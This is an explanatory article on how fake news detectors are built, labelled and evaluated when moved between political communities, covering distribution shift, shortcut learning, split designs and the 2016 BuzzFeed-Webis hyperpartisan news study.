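# Testing fake news detectors on political communities they were not trained on

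## Fake news detectors and political communities

A fake news detector is a program that classifies news items as reliable or unreliable after training on items labelled by people. Such programs are in demand because false stories are too numerous and change too quickly for human moderators to check. In political news, the training items often come mostly from one side. A detector trained mainly on right-leaning publishers may later have to classify items from left-leaning ones, or posts from a forum whose members discuss politics in quite different terms. Detectors often perform worse on these unfamiliar sources. How much of the drop is due to politics depends on what the detectors learn from their training items, and on who labelled those items and how.

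### How a detector learns

In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) built a typical detector from the ISOT corpus, a widely used public collection. It contains 21,417 genuine articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. Each article is labelled 0 for real or 1 for fake. Because a program cannot do arithmetic on prose, Verma then converted each article into a list of numbers, called features.

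Verma's features are weighted word counts of a kind known as TF-IDF (term frequency, inverse document frequency). A word that occurs tf times in an article, and in df of the N training articles, gets the value

(1 + ln tf) × (1 + ln((1 + N) / (1 + df)))

so a word counts for more if the article repeats it, and for less if most other articles contain it too. In a collection of 1,000 articles, the second factor is exactly 1 for a word that all of them contain and about 5.6 for a word that only nine contain. Verma computes these values for up to 50,000 single words and two-word phrases, then rescales each article's list so that length gives no advantage.

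A linear classifier gives each word a weight, positive if the word suggests the article is fake and negative if it suggests the article is real. It then multiplies each word's weight by its value in the article and adds up the results. Logistic regression, one such classifier, converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels. The classifier flags an article as fake if its score is above a decision threshold, such as 0.5. A higher threshold flags fewer real articles by mistake but misses more fake ones.

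Word counts are only one possible feature. *Hybrid Feature Combinations with CNN for Bangla Fake News Classification* (2026) also uses short sequences of characters and hand-built numerical descriptions of each text. Such style measures might record sentence length, punctuation or the share of emotional words. Neural detectors mostly do without hand-picked features. They start from a language model such as BERT, which has already been trained on a large body of general text and represents an article as a few hundred numbers that reflect its words in context. A classifier then learns from these numbers and the labels on the news articles. Neither kind of detector checks an article's claims against other sources. Both learn which wording goes with each label, and training will not correct this if the wording has little to do with truth.

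### Where the labels come from

*Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) describes three levels at which people can label news, from finest to coarsest. At the claim level, experts fact-check single statements. At the article level, they judge a whole document, which may mix true and false claims. At the publisher level, they rate an outlet on its record, and researchers then copy that rating to everything the outlet publishes, accurate or not. The choice of level depends on how much work labelling takes. There are far fewer publishers than articles, so a few hundred ratings can label millions of texts.

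Many studies take their publisher ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), an American website that Dave Van Zandt founded in 2015. Verhoeven and colleagues describe it as run by lay volunteers but say its ratings correlate well with those of professional fact-checkers. An older copy of MBFC's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions three volunteers and no paid employees. According to MBFC's *We are proud to be 100% Independent and 100% Human-Driven*, by July 2026 the site also had paid contractors and more than 11,000 ratings, and Van Zandt still made the final decisions.

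Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* requires a reviewer to read at least ten headlines and five full stories from each outlet, then score it for political bias and factual reporting. The bias score runs from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). Economic and social positions each make up 35% of it, and balance in news reporting and balance in editorials each make up 15%. The factual score depends on failed fact checks (40%), sourcing (25%), transparency about ownership and funding (25%) and one-sidedness (10%). Some outlets are also placed in warning categories, chiefly "Questionable" and "Conspiracy/Pseudoscience". These rules apply to reviews from January 2025 onwards, so older studies rely on earlier versions. The political scale is still fitted to the United States.

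To train a detector, researchers have to reduce the outlet categories to two classes. Verhoeven and colleagues count Questionable, Conspiracy/Pseudoscience and satire outlets as unreliable and all others as reliable.

The two ratings are not independent. One-sidedness lowers an outlet's factual score, and extreme bias is one of the grounds for calling an outlet Questionable. An outlet can therefore be classed as unreliable partly because it is very partisan, so a detector that has only learned to recognise strong partisanship will get some of those labels right.

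### What counts as a political community

The simplest way to define political communities is by publisher. Verhoeven and colleagues group MBFC's "Left" and "Extreme Left" outlets together, do the same for "Right" and "Extreme Right", and treat everything in between as centre, including outlets that lean mildly to one side.

Other researchers start with the people who share the news. Mok, Inzlicht and Anderson (2023), in *Echo Tunnels*, placed 10,000 Reddit forums on a scale from left to right. They computed which forums share commenters, then used the direction from r/progressive to r/Conservative as the political axis. On this axis, r/democrats is 4.67 standard deviations to the left of the average forum, r/Conservative is 5.82 to the right, and a ukulele forum is almost exactly in the middle.

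A community can also be a set of users who share the same news, even if they never meet in a forum. *Right and left, partisanship predicts (asymmetric) vulnerability to misinformation* (Nikolov, Flammini and Menczer, 2021) studied more than 15,000 Twitter accounts from June 2017. Each news site had a score from −1 to +1 based on the politics of its Facebook audience, and a user's partisanship was the average score of the sites they linked to. The network of who followed and retweeted whom formed two dense clusters, one liberal and one conservative.

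These definitions can label the same article differently. If a conservative forum links to a story in the left-wing magazine *Mother Jones* to mock it, the story counts as left-wing by its publisher and right-wing by the forum. Nikolov and colleagues assume that sharing a link usually means approving of it, which is plausible for most links but wrong for some. The difference matters for a detector because two groups of publishers write different texts, whereas two groups of users may choose from the same texts.

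### What can change between communities

Let x be the text of an item, represented as features, and y its label. Three things can differ between the community that supplied the training data and the one where the detector is used.

One is p(x), the mix of texts. Ideology changes it through vocabulary, as when one side writes "undocumented immigrants" and the other "illegal aliens". Topic changes it when one community posts mostly about gun rights and another about the climate, and writing style changes it when one consists of opinion blogs and the other of news reports. If p(x) changes but any given text would still get the same label, statisticians call this covariate shift. The correct rule is then the same in both communities, but the detector may have learned only part of it. For example, it has no weight for a word that never occurred in training.

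Another is p(y), the share of fake items. Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data*, from July 2026, counts 1,231 low-credibility outlets on the right and 527 on the left. The database contains more right-leaning outlets (4,172 score +2 or higher, and 3,206 score −2 or lower), but not nearly enough to explain that ratio. MBFC attributes the gap partly to which sites people submit for review and partly to large networks of right-leaning sites with poor sourcing, so the counts are a better guide to its database than to American news as a whole.

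Nikolov and colleagues found that more partisan Twitter users, on both the left and the right, shared a higher proportion of links to low-quality sites. The correlation was 0.64 on the left and 0.69 on the right. The study included only users who had shared at least one such link, which excluded 30% of active left-leaning users and 5% of right-leaning ones, so the two sides probably differ more than the correlations suggest.

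The proportion of fake news, p(y), also varies by topic. In the 2020 articles that Verhoeven and colleagues collected, unreliable publishers published 39.6% of the articles about the Biden administration and 13.7% of those about entertainment and sport. Style presumably matters too, with communities that share anonymous blogs seeing more fake news than those that share agency reports.

The last is p(y|x), the probability that an item is fake given its text. A change in this probability is called concept shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with the names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States. In political news, a hostile mention of a senator may be typical of fake stories in one community and of ordinary reporting in another (ideology). Articles about vaccine injuries may come mainly from hoax sites in one community and from medical reporters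 in another (topic). Angry prose may help identify unreliable outlets among centrist publishers but be of little help among partisan ones, where reliable outlets use it too (style).

Concept shift can occur even when the texts are identical. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) associates it with classes that people define relative to a frame of reference. "Unreliable" is arguably such a class, since two raters may set different thresholds for it.

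The three quantities do not change independently, since Bayes' rule gives p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x). If fakes become rarer while fake and reliable articles each keep their usual wording, an article containing a suspicious phrase is less likely to be fake than before. Papers also differ in what they mean by "label shift". *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses it for a change in p(y), while *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) uses it for concept shift.

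### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on whether the news is true. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a politician's name appears in 60% of fake articles and 20% of reliable ones in community A, but in 20% of fake articles and 40% of reliable ones in community B. A detector trained on A learns to flag articles containing the name, so in B it flags a larger share of reliable articles than fake ones.

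On 100 fake and 100 reliable articles from A, the rule catches 60 fakes and correctly passes 80 reliable articles, for an accuracy of 70% (140 of 200). On the same number of each from B, it catches 20 fakes and passes 60 reliable articles, for an accuracy of 40%, which is worse than random guessing. Half the articles are fake in both communities, so p(y) is the same, but p(y|x) differs. An article containing the name is fake with probability 75% in A (60 of 80) and 33% in B (20 of 60). Reversing the rule would give 60% accuracy on B, but nobody can know that without labelled articles from B.

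Real data contain shortcuts nearly as crude. In the ISOT corpus, Verma found the name of the news agency in 99.2% of real articles and 0.04% of fake ones. Deleting it, along with duplicate articles and topic tags, only lowered the detector's F1 score (defined below) from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Without the 1,000 most heavily weighted words, it still reached 0.926. The remaining cue was apparently house style, which is spread too thinly over the whole vocabulary for any list of banned words to remove.

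*Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021) tested this more directly by randomly shuffling the labels among news sites, so that a model could score well only by memorising each site's label. RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, was only about 2% less accurate than when it was trained on the true labels.

The association between a politician's name and fake news can reverse, much as in the invented example, though the clearest case is a reversal over time. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, counted items that mention Donald Trump in a dataset from the Chinese platform Weibo. Of these items, 3% were fake from 2010 to 2017, compared with 67% in 2018. The earlier figure is based on 29 items, one of which was fake.

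### Measuring performance

Studies report different scores, and each kind of shift affects them differently. The table shows how the invented rule scores on A, on B, and on a version of A in which only one article in ten is fake and nothing else has changed.

| Measure | Meaning | A, half fake | B, half fake | A, 10% fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | 70% | 40% | 78% |
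| Precision | Share of flagged articles that are fake | 75% | 33% | 25% |
| Recall | Share of fake articles that the detector flags | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class, here the fake class | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| False-positive rate | Share of reliable articles wrongly flagged | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| False-negative rate | Share of fake articles wrongly passed | 40% | 80% | 40% |
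| AUC (area under the ROC curve) | Chance that a random fake article scores higher than a random reliable one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| MCC (Matthews correlation coefficient) | Correlation between verdicts and labels; 0 is guessing, 1 is perfect | 0.41 | −0.22 | 0.28 |

In the last column, the detector distinguishes fake from reliable articles as well as before, and its AUC and both error rates are unchanged. Precision still falls from 75% to 25%, because most of the flagged articles are now reliable, and F1 falls with it. Accuracy rises, but a detector that flagged nothing would be 90% accurate. Verhoeven and colleagues report MCC alongside F1 because MCC depends less on the share of fakes, though the table shows that it is still somewhat affected. F1 may therefore drop from one community to another only because their shares of fake news differ.

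Verma separated these effects in a test that trained a detector on some topics and scored it on others. F1 fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067. After the test articles were resampled to match the share of fakes in training, F1 was 0.9427, so most of the drop came from the changed share and a threshold that no longer suited it. The detector also became worse at ranking fakes above real articles. Average precision, which measures this without a threshold, dropped by 5.2 points. DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, lost 12.9 points in the same test, despite an F1 of 0.9995 on validation articles from its training topics.

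## How a test across communities is designed

Researchers must test a detector on articles that were not in its training data. Some designs exclude only those articles from training, while others also exclude their publishers, their political side or the entire dataset they come from. Each broader exclusion makes the test articles less like the training articles, and scores usually fall. It also changes more things at once, which makes the fall harder to explain.

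### Four ways to divide the data

In a random split, researchers shuffle all the articles and set some aside for testing, so nearly every publisher has articles in both the training and test sets. If each article takes its label from its publisher, a detector can do well by memorising outlets. The score then measures how well the detector labels new articles from outlets that people have already rated, and a list of those outlets would do the same job without machine learning.

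A publisher split puts all of an outlet's articles in either the training set or the test set. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, this reduced RoBERTa's accuracy from 96.9% to an average of 80.4% across five splits with different test outlets. Accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 90%, and was higher for outlets whose articles resembled those of a training outlet with the same label. Several publisher splits are therefore needed to show whether a detector has learned anything that holds beyond familiar outlets. They don't test whether it works on a different political community, because left-leaning and right-leaning outlets usually appear in both sets.

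Holding out one political side tests whether a detector works on a political community it was not trained on. Verhoeven and colleagues train on right-leaning and centrist outlets and test on left-leaning ones, then do the reverse. Every test outlet is also new to the detector, so some of any drop in performance would have occurred without a change of politics. To estimate the political part fairly, researchers need to compare the result with an ordinary publisher split that has about as many training articles. Even then, there are only two sides to hold out, whereas researchers can redraw a publisher split as often as they like.

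The most severe design tests a detector on an entirely different dataset from the one it was trained on. Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection*, trained detectors on one of ten English datasets and tested them on the other nine. They also trained on nine and tested on the tenth. The datasets differ in topic, source, date, genre (some contain tweets and others full articles) and labelling rules, for example on satire or partly false claims. Dell'Oglio and colleagues say their experiments cannot separate the effects of these differences.

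*Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) ran similar tests on 12 datasets of texts labeled for political leaning, and every model did worse on datasets it was not trained on. A detector that does well on a new dataset is probably also robust to a change of community, but a poor result may have causes unrelated to politics.

### Two splits with one test set

Switching from a random split to a publisher split normally changes both the training and the test articles. In *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) kept the test articles fixed. Their program predicts whether an article leans left, centre or right, not whether it is false, but the design would work just as well for predicting reliability.

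One dataset contains 34,737 articles by 73 outlets, collected from AllSides, an American website that rates the political leaning of individual articles. Only 1,080 of the articles (3.1%) have a different label from their outlet, so a program that recognises the outlet will nearly always get the leaning right.

Baly and colleagues built their test set from 100 articles from each of 12 outlets, which left 5,470 other articles from those outlets. In the publisher split, they discarded the remaining articles and trained only on other outlets. In the random split, they mixed them into the training and validation data (validation articles are used to tune a program's settings). They tested both versions on the same 1,200 articles.

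BERT reached a macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three classes, of 80.2 with the random split and 35.5 with the publisher split. Accuracy fell from 79.8% to 36.8%, below the 41.7% that always guessing the most common class would have given. Both splits used the same test articles, so the cause must lie in the training data. The amount of training data is very unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 45 points in macro-F1, since the random split had only 17% more training articles (26,828 against 22,969).

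A much better explanation is that BERT recognized the outlets. Baly and colleagues had removed the names of outlets and authors from the texts, but when they trained BERT to identify the outlet, it picked the right one out of 73 for 80% of articles. To make this ability less useful, they also trained BERT to represent each article as more similar to one with the same leaning from another outlet than to one with a different leaning from the same outlet. Accuracy on the unseen outlets rose to 51.4%, which supports the explanation but is still far below 79.8%.

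Each of these figures comes from one training run and one choice of 12 test outlets. Baly and colleagues did not leave any political side out of training, so the figures measure the effect of unfamiliar outlets but not of unfamiliar politics.

### Harder articles or failed transfer

Most studies of political communities do not keep the test articles fixed. They train a detector on community A, test it on other articles from A and then on articles from B, and report the difference. Let S(A,B) be the score of a detector trained on A and tested on B. The reported drop then has two parts:

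S(A,A) − S(A,B) = [S(A,A) − S(B,B)] + [S(B,B) − S(A,B)]

The difference S(A,A) − S(B,B) is how much harder B is than A when each detector is tested on the community it was trained on. The difference S(B,B) − S(A,B) is the transfer loss, or how much worse a detector trained on A does on B than one trained on B.

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) argue in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* that researchers should report both parts. The last three rows of this table use the scores from their illustration.

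| Case | S(A,A) | S(B,B) | S(A,B) | Reported drop | Extra difficulty of B | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B equally hard | 90 | 90 | 75 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| B harder | 90 | 80 | 75 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| B much harder | 90 | 70 | 75 | 15 | 20 | −5 |
| B easier | 70 | 90 | 85 | −15 | −20 | 5 |

Without S(B,B), the first three cases look identical, even though the detector transfers badly in one of them and outperforms B's own detector on B in another. When B is easier, a study without S(B,B) would report an improvement and miss the transfer loss.

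Training on more articles from B is the obvious remedy for a transfer loss. It would do little if B is harder to classify, for example because its reliable and unreliable outlets write alike or because more of its labels are wrong.

Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 such changes of domain in seven language tasks, none of which was fake news detection. For models trained on labelled examples, the extra difficulty of the new domain accounted for at least 75% of the variation in reported drops in five tasks, but only 34% and 27% in the two sentiment tasks. The sentiment tasks are probably the closest of the seven to fake news detection, so most drops between political communities may not be due to difficulty alone.

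The obstacle to measuring S(B,B) is usually a shortage of labels. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying distribution shift, recommends training one model on A and another on B, then testing both on B, but none of its datasets had enough labelled data from B to train a comparable model on B alone. Where possible, it instead trains on a mixture of A and B and tests on B. A model trained on the mixture may do worse on B than one trained only on B, so this substitute can understate the transfer loss. The random split of Baly and colleagues is a comparison of this kind, with the 12 test outlets as B. Those outlets supplied about one in six of the articles used for training and validation.

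Testing in both directions should solve the problem, but only if each training set contains a single community, because the starting score for the test from B to A is then S(B,B). Verhoeven and colleagues test both directions, but they include centrist outlets in training each time and take the starting score from the same mixture. Neither test therefore provides S(B,B) for the side held out in the other.

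### The share of fake items

The rule about the politician's name scored lower on precision, F1 and MCC when fakes became rarer, though its error rates stayed the same. Suppose a better detector catches 80% of fake articles and wrongly flags 10% of reliable ones. Of 1,000 articles from A, 500 are fake, so it flags 400 fake articles and 50 reliable ones. Of 1,000 from B, only 140 are fake, so it flags 112 fake articles and 86 reliable ones. Precision falls from 0.89 to 0.57, F1 from 0.84 to 0.66 and MCC from 0.70 to 0.61.

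The general formulas show why. Let π be the share of items that are fake, t the share of fake items that the detector catches and f its false-positive rate. The share of all items that it flags is q = πt + (1 − π)f, and

precision = πt / q

F1 = 2πt / (π + q)

MCC = (t − f) × √(π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q)))

All three depend on π. In this example, the F1 score for the reliable class moves the other way, rising from 0.86 to 0.93. A paper could report a serious decline or a clear improvement from the same verdicts, depending on which class's F1 score it included.

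In the decomposition, most of this effect counts as extra difficulty, because S(B,B) and S(A,B) are measured on the same test articles, with the same share of fakes. But some of it can count as transfer loss. A detector trained on B has learned that fakes are rare there and will tend to flag fewer articles, which gives it an advantage unrelated to B's language. Resampling the test articles, as Verma did, removes the difference in the share of fakes. If researchers keep all 140 fake articles from B and a random 140 of the reliable ones, the expected precision returns to 0.89.

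### A limit on the error in a new community

Learning theory offers a guarantee about transfer, though a weak one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider all the detectors of some type, such as all linear classifiers with a given set of features. They proved that each of these detectors satisfies

error on B ≤ error on A + ½ d(A,B) + λ

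where an error is the share of articles that the detector gets wrong. (When researchers estimate d from samples, the bound has a further term, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

An ordinary test within the training community measures the error on A. The divergence d(A,B) measures how different the two sets of texts are, as far as this type of detector can register. Any two detectors of this type can be compared by the share of articles on which they disagree, first in A and then in B. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two shares for any pair of detectors, so half of it lies between 0 and 1.

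Estimating this kind of divergence takes no reliability labels. Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell A's articles from B's. If it gets a share a of A's articles wrong and a share b of B's, the estimate is 2(1 − a − b). Guessing gives 0, and a classifier that errs on 10% of each gives 1.6. For linear classifiers, the divergence in the bound is at least as large as the one this method estimates. Half of 1.6 is 0.8, so the bound would permit an error of 80% or more on B, which makes it too loose to be useful. Left-wing and right-wing outlets are probably about that easy to tell apart, given how well BERT distinguished 73 outlets. The theorem therefore can't rule out that a detector will fail on B, but the detector may still work, since the communities may differ in ways that have little to do with its reliability predictions.

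The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of the errors on A and B that any single detector of the type can achieve. It is close to zero if one such detector works well in both communities, and large if their labels conflict. Suppose that A and B circulate exactly the same articles but label 30% of them differently. The divergence is zero, but every detector is wrong about each disputed article in one community or the other, so λ is at least 0.3, and a detector that is perfect on A gets 30% of B wrong. If the labels disagree on every article, λ is 1 and the bound allows a detector to be wrong about everything in B.

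Unlabelled articles cannot reveal such a conflict. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) also notes that λ is usually intractable to compute, and derives a bound that replaces it with an explicit distance between the two communities' labelling rules. Methods that make the articles of two communities look alike to a detector reduce only the divergence. This may not be enough if no detector has a low error on both communities, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out.

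Ben-David and colleagues expected differences in labelling to be small in practice. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on one group of users and then used for a new user, and people mostly agree about what spam is. That assumption is less safe for political news. Labels based on the publisher can conflict even if a single website rates every outlet. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* describes a 2018 *Daily Mail* article about a lawsuit by the politician Roy Moore against the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The article was reliable and much like the BBC's coverage that day, but it was labelled "unreliable" because of the *Mail*'s rating. If one community reads the BBC's version and another reads the *Mail*'s, almost the same text has opposite labels in the two communities.

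### Controls for a sound test

The detectors in a comparison should be trained on the same number of articles. Otherwise S(B,B) may be low only because B has fewer labelled articles, which would make the transfer loss look too small. When *WILDS* trains on a mixture, it typically replaces some of A's examples with B's instead of adding them, so that the total stays about the same.

Topics and dates need to match between the communities. If A's articles come from an election year and B's from the year after, the test measures the effect of time as well as politics. The data of Baly and colleagues are good in this respect because AllSides collects coverage of the same events from left, centre and right. Within a community, however, it is safer to separate training and test articles by date. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* counted more than 100 articles from over 60 outlets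 about a North American trade agreement in just two days of October 2018, and a detector might recognise such a story from training. The paper found no clear sign of this when models trained on 2018 articles classified 2019 articles, but still recommends the precaution. Taking the training articles for both communities from one period and all the test articles from a later one meets both needs.

The test publishers should be new to every detector, including the one that supplies S(B,B). If B's detector has seen the test publishers in training and A's has not, the transfer loss will include the advantage of recognising publishers, which was very large in the experiment by Baly and colleagues. Several draws of test publishers are better than one because accuracy varied so much between publisher splits.

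Before running a test across communities, researchers can quickly check a dataset for shortcuts by training a simple word-count model on it. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* tried this on FakeNewsNet, a collection of articles from fact-checking websites. The word-count model reached about 78% accuracy using only the titles, compared with 81% for a BERT model that also had the article text. The words it associated most strongly with unreliable news included "brad", "pitt" and "jenner". Researchers can learn little about political news from a dataset like this, however carefully they divide it.

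Studies should also report the share of fake items in every training and test set, and test transfer between communities in both directions. Detectors may transfer better from left-wing to right-wing communities than the other way around, which a test in only one direction can't show.

Finally, a test needs to report error rates separately for each side, because a detector can be equally accurate on both and still treat them very differently. Suppose half the articles on each side are fake. On the left, a detector catches 75% of the fake articles and wrongly flags 5% of the reliable ones. On the right, it catches 95% and wrongly flags 25%. Its accuracy is 85% on both sides, but a platform that removed everything it flagged would delete 25% of the reliable articles from right-leaning outlets and 5% of those from left-leaning ones.

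## Nine publishers from the 2016 US election: training with one side left out

In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017) trained detectors on one political side and tested them on the other, in both directions and always on publishers that were not in the training data. Their main test was to separate hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) articles from mainstream ones, whether or not the articles were true. If the extremes on both sides write alike, a detector that relies on partisan style might also work on the side it wasn't trained on. They also tried to tell true articles from false ones, with much less success.

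### The BuzzFeed-Webis corpus

The labels come from journalists at BuzzFeed News, who checked every post on nine Facebook pages over seven weekdays in September 2016, 2,282 posts in all. Three pages belonged to mainstream publishers (ABC News, CNN and Politico), three to left-wing ones (Addicting Info, Occupy Democrats and The Other 98%) and three to right-wing ones (Eagle Rising, Freedom Daily and Right Wing News). Potthast and colleagues archived the linked articles they could still find.

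| Publishers | Articles | Mostly true | Mixture of true and false | Mostly false | No factual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 826 | 806 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Left-wing | 256 | 182 | 51 | 15 | 8 |
| Right-wing | 545 | 276 | 153 | 72 | 44 |

Potthast and colleagues count the "mixture" and "mostly false" articles as fake, which gives 299 fakes, 97% of them from hyperpartisan publishers. Among articles with factual content, 45% of right-wing articles were fake, compared with 27% of left-wing ones and 1% of mainstream ones.

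The corpus labels individual articles, which is unusual for a corpus of this kind, but the raters judged the whole Facebook post, including the headline. BuzzFeed News reports that posts often got the "mixture" rating because a misleading headline or share line appeared above an accurate text. One Addicting Info headline said that Donald Trump had lost the support of a police union, when the article only quoted a union official who was mildly critical of him. The text of that article contains no false claim that could be used to train a detector.

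### Leaving out the left or the right

The detectors were random forests, which are large sets of decision trees. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the training articles and classifies articles using a series of yes-or-no tests on their features. The forest's prediction is the most common classification among its trees.

One detector used style features: sequences of up to three characters, common function words or parts of speech, ten readability scores, and the frequency of words from psychological and social dictionaries. It also used the share of quoted words, the share of external links, and the number and length of paragraphs. The other used word counts, which mainly reflect topic. The style features can also reflect topic, since a sequence of three characters can capture part of a politician's name.

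Each experiment had three rounds. In each round, Potthast and colleagues tested the detector on one publisher from each orientation and trained it on the others. To train without the left, they also removed the remaining left-wing publishers. They then duplicated randomly chosen hyperpartisan articles until there were as many hyperpartisan articles as mainstream ones.

The table gives the share of each group that the detectors classified correctly. The last two columns give balanced accuracies calculated from those shares. Each is the average of the shares of hyperpartisan and mainstream articles classified correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

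| Features | Hyperpartisan training articles | Left | Right | Mainstream | Balanced accuracy, left | Balanced accuracy, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Right only | 74% | 84% | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Style | Left only | 68% | 66% | 74% | 71% | 70% |
| Style | Both sides | 90% | 89% | 62% | 76% | 75.5% |
| Word counts | Right only | 68% | 77% | 78% | 73% | 77.5% |
| Word counts | Left only | 50% | 48% | 87% | 68.5% | 67.5% |
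| Word counts | Both sides | 79% | 85% | 60% | 69.5% | 72.5% |

The style detector recognised 74% of left-wing articles as hyperpartisan when it was trained without any, compared with 90% when it was trained on both sides. For right-wing articles, the figures were 66% and 89%. The word-count detector did worse when the tested side was left out of training, recognising 68% of left-wing articles and 48% of right-wing ones. Potthast and colleagues concluded that left-wing and right-wing articles are not very different in style.

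The mainstream column complicates this, because a detector that flagged every article would recognise 100% of both sides and be useless. By balanced accuracy, the word-count detector does slightly better than the style detector on the held-out left (73% against 70%) and slightly worse on the held-out right (67.5% against 70%). Averaged over the two sides, their scores are nearly the same, at about 70%.

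In the conference version of the paper, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2018) kept the held-out figures for left and right but dropped the mainstream column. When trained without right-wing articles, the word-count detector flagged 48% of right-wing articles but only 13% of mainstream ones. The paper describes this detector's performance as close to random, but random flagging would have flagged both groups equally often. The detector also recognised only 50% of left-wing articles, even though it had trained on that side, so its main problem was that it flagged too few articles.

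The style detector also flagged fewer articles when a side was missing. It wrongly flagged 38% of mainstream articles after training on both sides, 34% after training without the left and 26% after training without the right. There were 801 different hyperpartisan articles available for training with both sides, 545 without the left and 256 without the right, and a detector learns less from duplicates than from new examples.

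If a stricter threshold lowers both rates by the same number of points, it accounts for 4 of the 16 points lost on the left and 12 of the 23 lost on the right. The true split could be different. A measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, such as AUC, would settle it, but the paper reports none. Balanced accuracy falls by only about 6 points in each case, partly because it averages the loss with the gain on mainstream articles.

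### How much of the loss is political

The rest of the loss might not come from politics either, because leaving out a side also removes half of the hyperpartisan publishers from training. It is fairer to compare the two style detectors that each trained on one side. On left-wing articles, the detector trained on the right has a balanced accuracy of 70% and the one trained on the left has 71%, so the transfer loss is 1 point. On right-wing articles, the loss is 5 points (70% against 75%).

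The right-wing publishers supplied about twice as many articles as the left-wing ones, which probably helps the detector trained on the right in both comparisons. That would make the 1-point loss too small and the 5-point loss too large as measures of the effect of changing politics. If the advantage is about equal in both directions, it cancels out in the average, which is 3 points. For word counts, the two losses are −4.5 and 10 points, which also average about 3. So changing politics did little harm to detectors using either kind of feature, at least in telling hyperpartisan from mainstream news.

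These differences are small, and they come from a test with only three publishers on each side. One of them, The Other 98%, supplied just 30 articles. Potthast and colleagues give no scores for the separate rounds. Different outlets could easily have shifted the results by several points.

### Unmasking

Potthast and colleagues also found evidence for a shared hyperpartisan style using unmasking, a method that Moshe Koppel and Jonathan Schler introduced in 2004 to judge whether two texts have the same author. A linear classifier first learns to tell the texts apart from the frequencies of the 250 most common words. The researcher then repeatedly removes the most useful features and retrains the classifier. If the texts have the same author, they tend to differ in only a few habits, so accuracy collapses once those features are gone. Accuracy falls more slowly for texts by different authors,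 which differ in many ways.

Potthast and colleagues replaced the two texts with two sets of 100 articles, each from a different political orientation, and averaged the results over five runs. Accuracy fell faster for left against right than for either side against the mainstream. By this measure, the left-wing and right-wing articles were more like each other than like the mainstream ones. All three accuracy curves fell quickly, which they attributed to every article in the corpus being news. They compared the curves by eye, without a statistical test.

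A third result gives more mixed evidence that left-wing and right-wing articles share a style. A style detector that had to choose between left, right and mainstream recognised only 20% of left-wing articles, and it labelled 66% of the rest as right-wing, which fits a shared style. But 60% of its errors on right-wing articles were to label them mainstream, which is hard to square with one.

Potthast and colleagues attribute the shared style to extremism. In their conference slides, they ask whether it supports the "horseshoe theory", the idea that the far left and far right resemble each other, and say that answering this would take a large-scale analysis. The shared style could also be that of websites written for Facebook. According to BuzzFeed News, the six hyperpartisan pages and their websites largely recycled material from elsewhere. Their articles averaged about 400 words, compared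 with 692 for the mainstream publishers, all of which were large news organisations.

Simple formatting differences aren't enough to explain the results. A detector that used only features of paragraphs, quotations and links separated hyperpartisan from mainstream articles with 56% accuracy, compared with 75% for the full set of style features. But small websites and newsrooms could still differ in tone and sentence structure, whatever their politics. Testing this would require politically neutral small websites or hyperpartisan newspapers, and the corpus has neither.

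### Later work on hyperpartisan news

Sánchez-Junquera, Rosso and colleagues (2019) came closest to a replication in *Unmasking Bias in News*. They removed 72 faulty items from the corpus, including empty pages and duplicates, and kept the same division of publishers. Despite the title, they used masking, which replaces chosen words with asterisks, instead of Koppel's unmasking method. They masked all but the 500 most common English words to isolate style, and masked only those 500 to isolate topic.

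Their best detector classified articles as left, right or mainstream with a macro-F1 of 0.57 using style alone, 0.66 using topic alone and 0.70 using the full text. Its most heavily weighted features included fragments of "Donald" for the left and "Hillary" for the right. Another was "cnn", a shortcut for recognising mainstream articles that was of little use when CNN was left out of training or, as they observed, when the test articles came from other publishers.

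Sánchez-Junquera, Rosso and colleagues (2021), in *Masking and Transformer-based Models for Hyperpartisanship Detection in News*, then tried BERT on the same articles. It recognised 75% of left-wing articles, compared with 16% for the original style detector when they reran its code on the cleaned corpus. Macro-F1 rose from 0.61 to 0.86. A better model that can use content as well as style can therefore tell the two sides apart quite easily. This doesn't refute a shared style, but a modern detector need not treat left and right alike. Neither paper left a side out of training, so neither tested the 74% and 66% figures.

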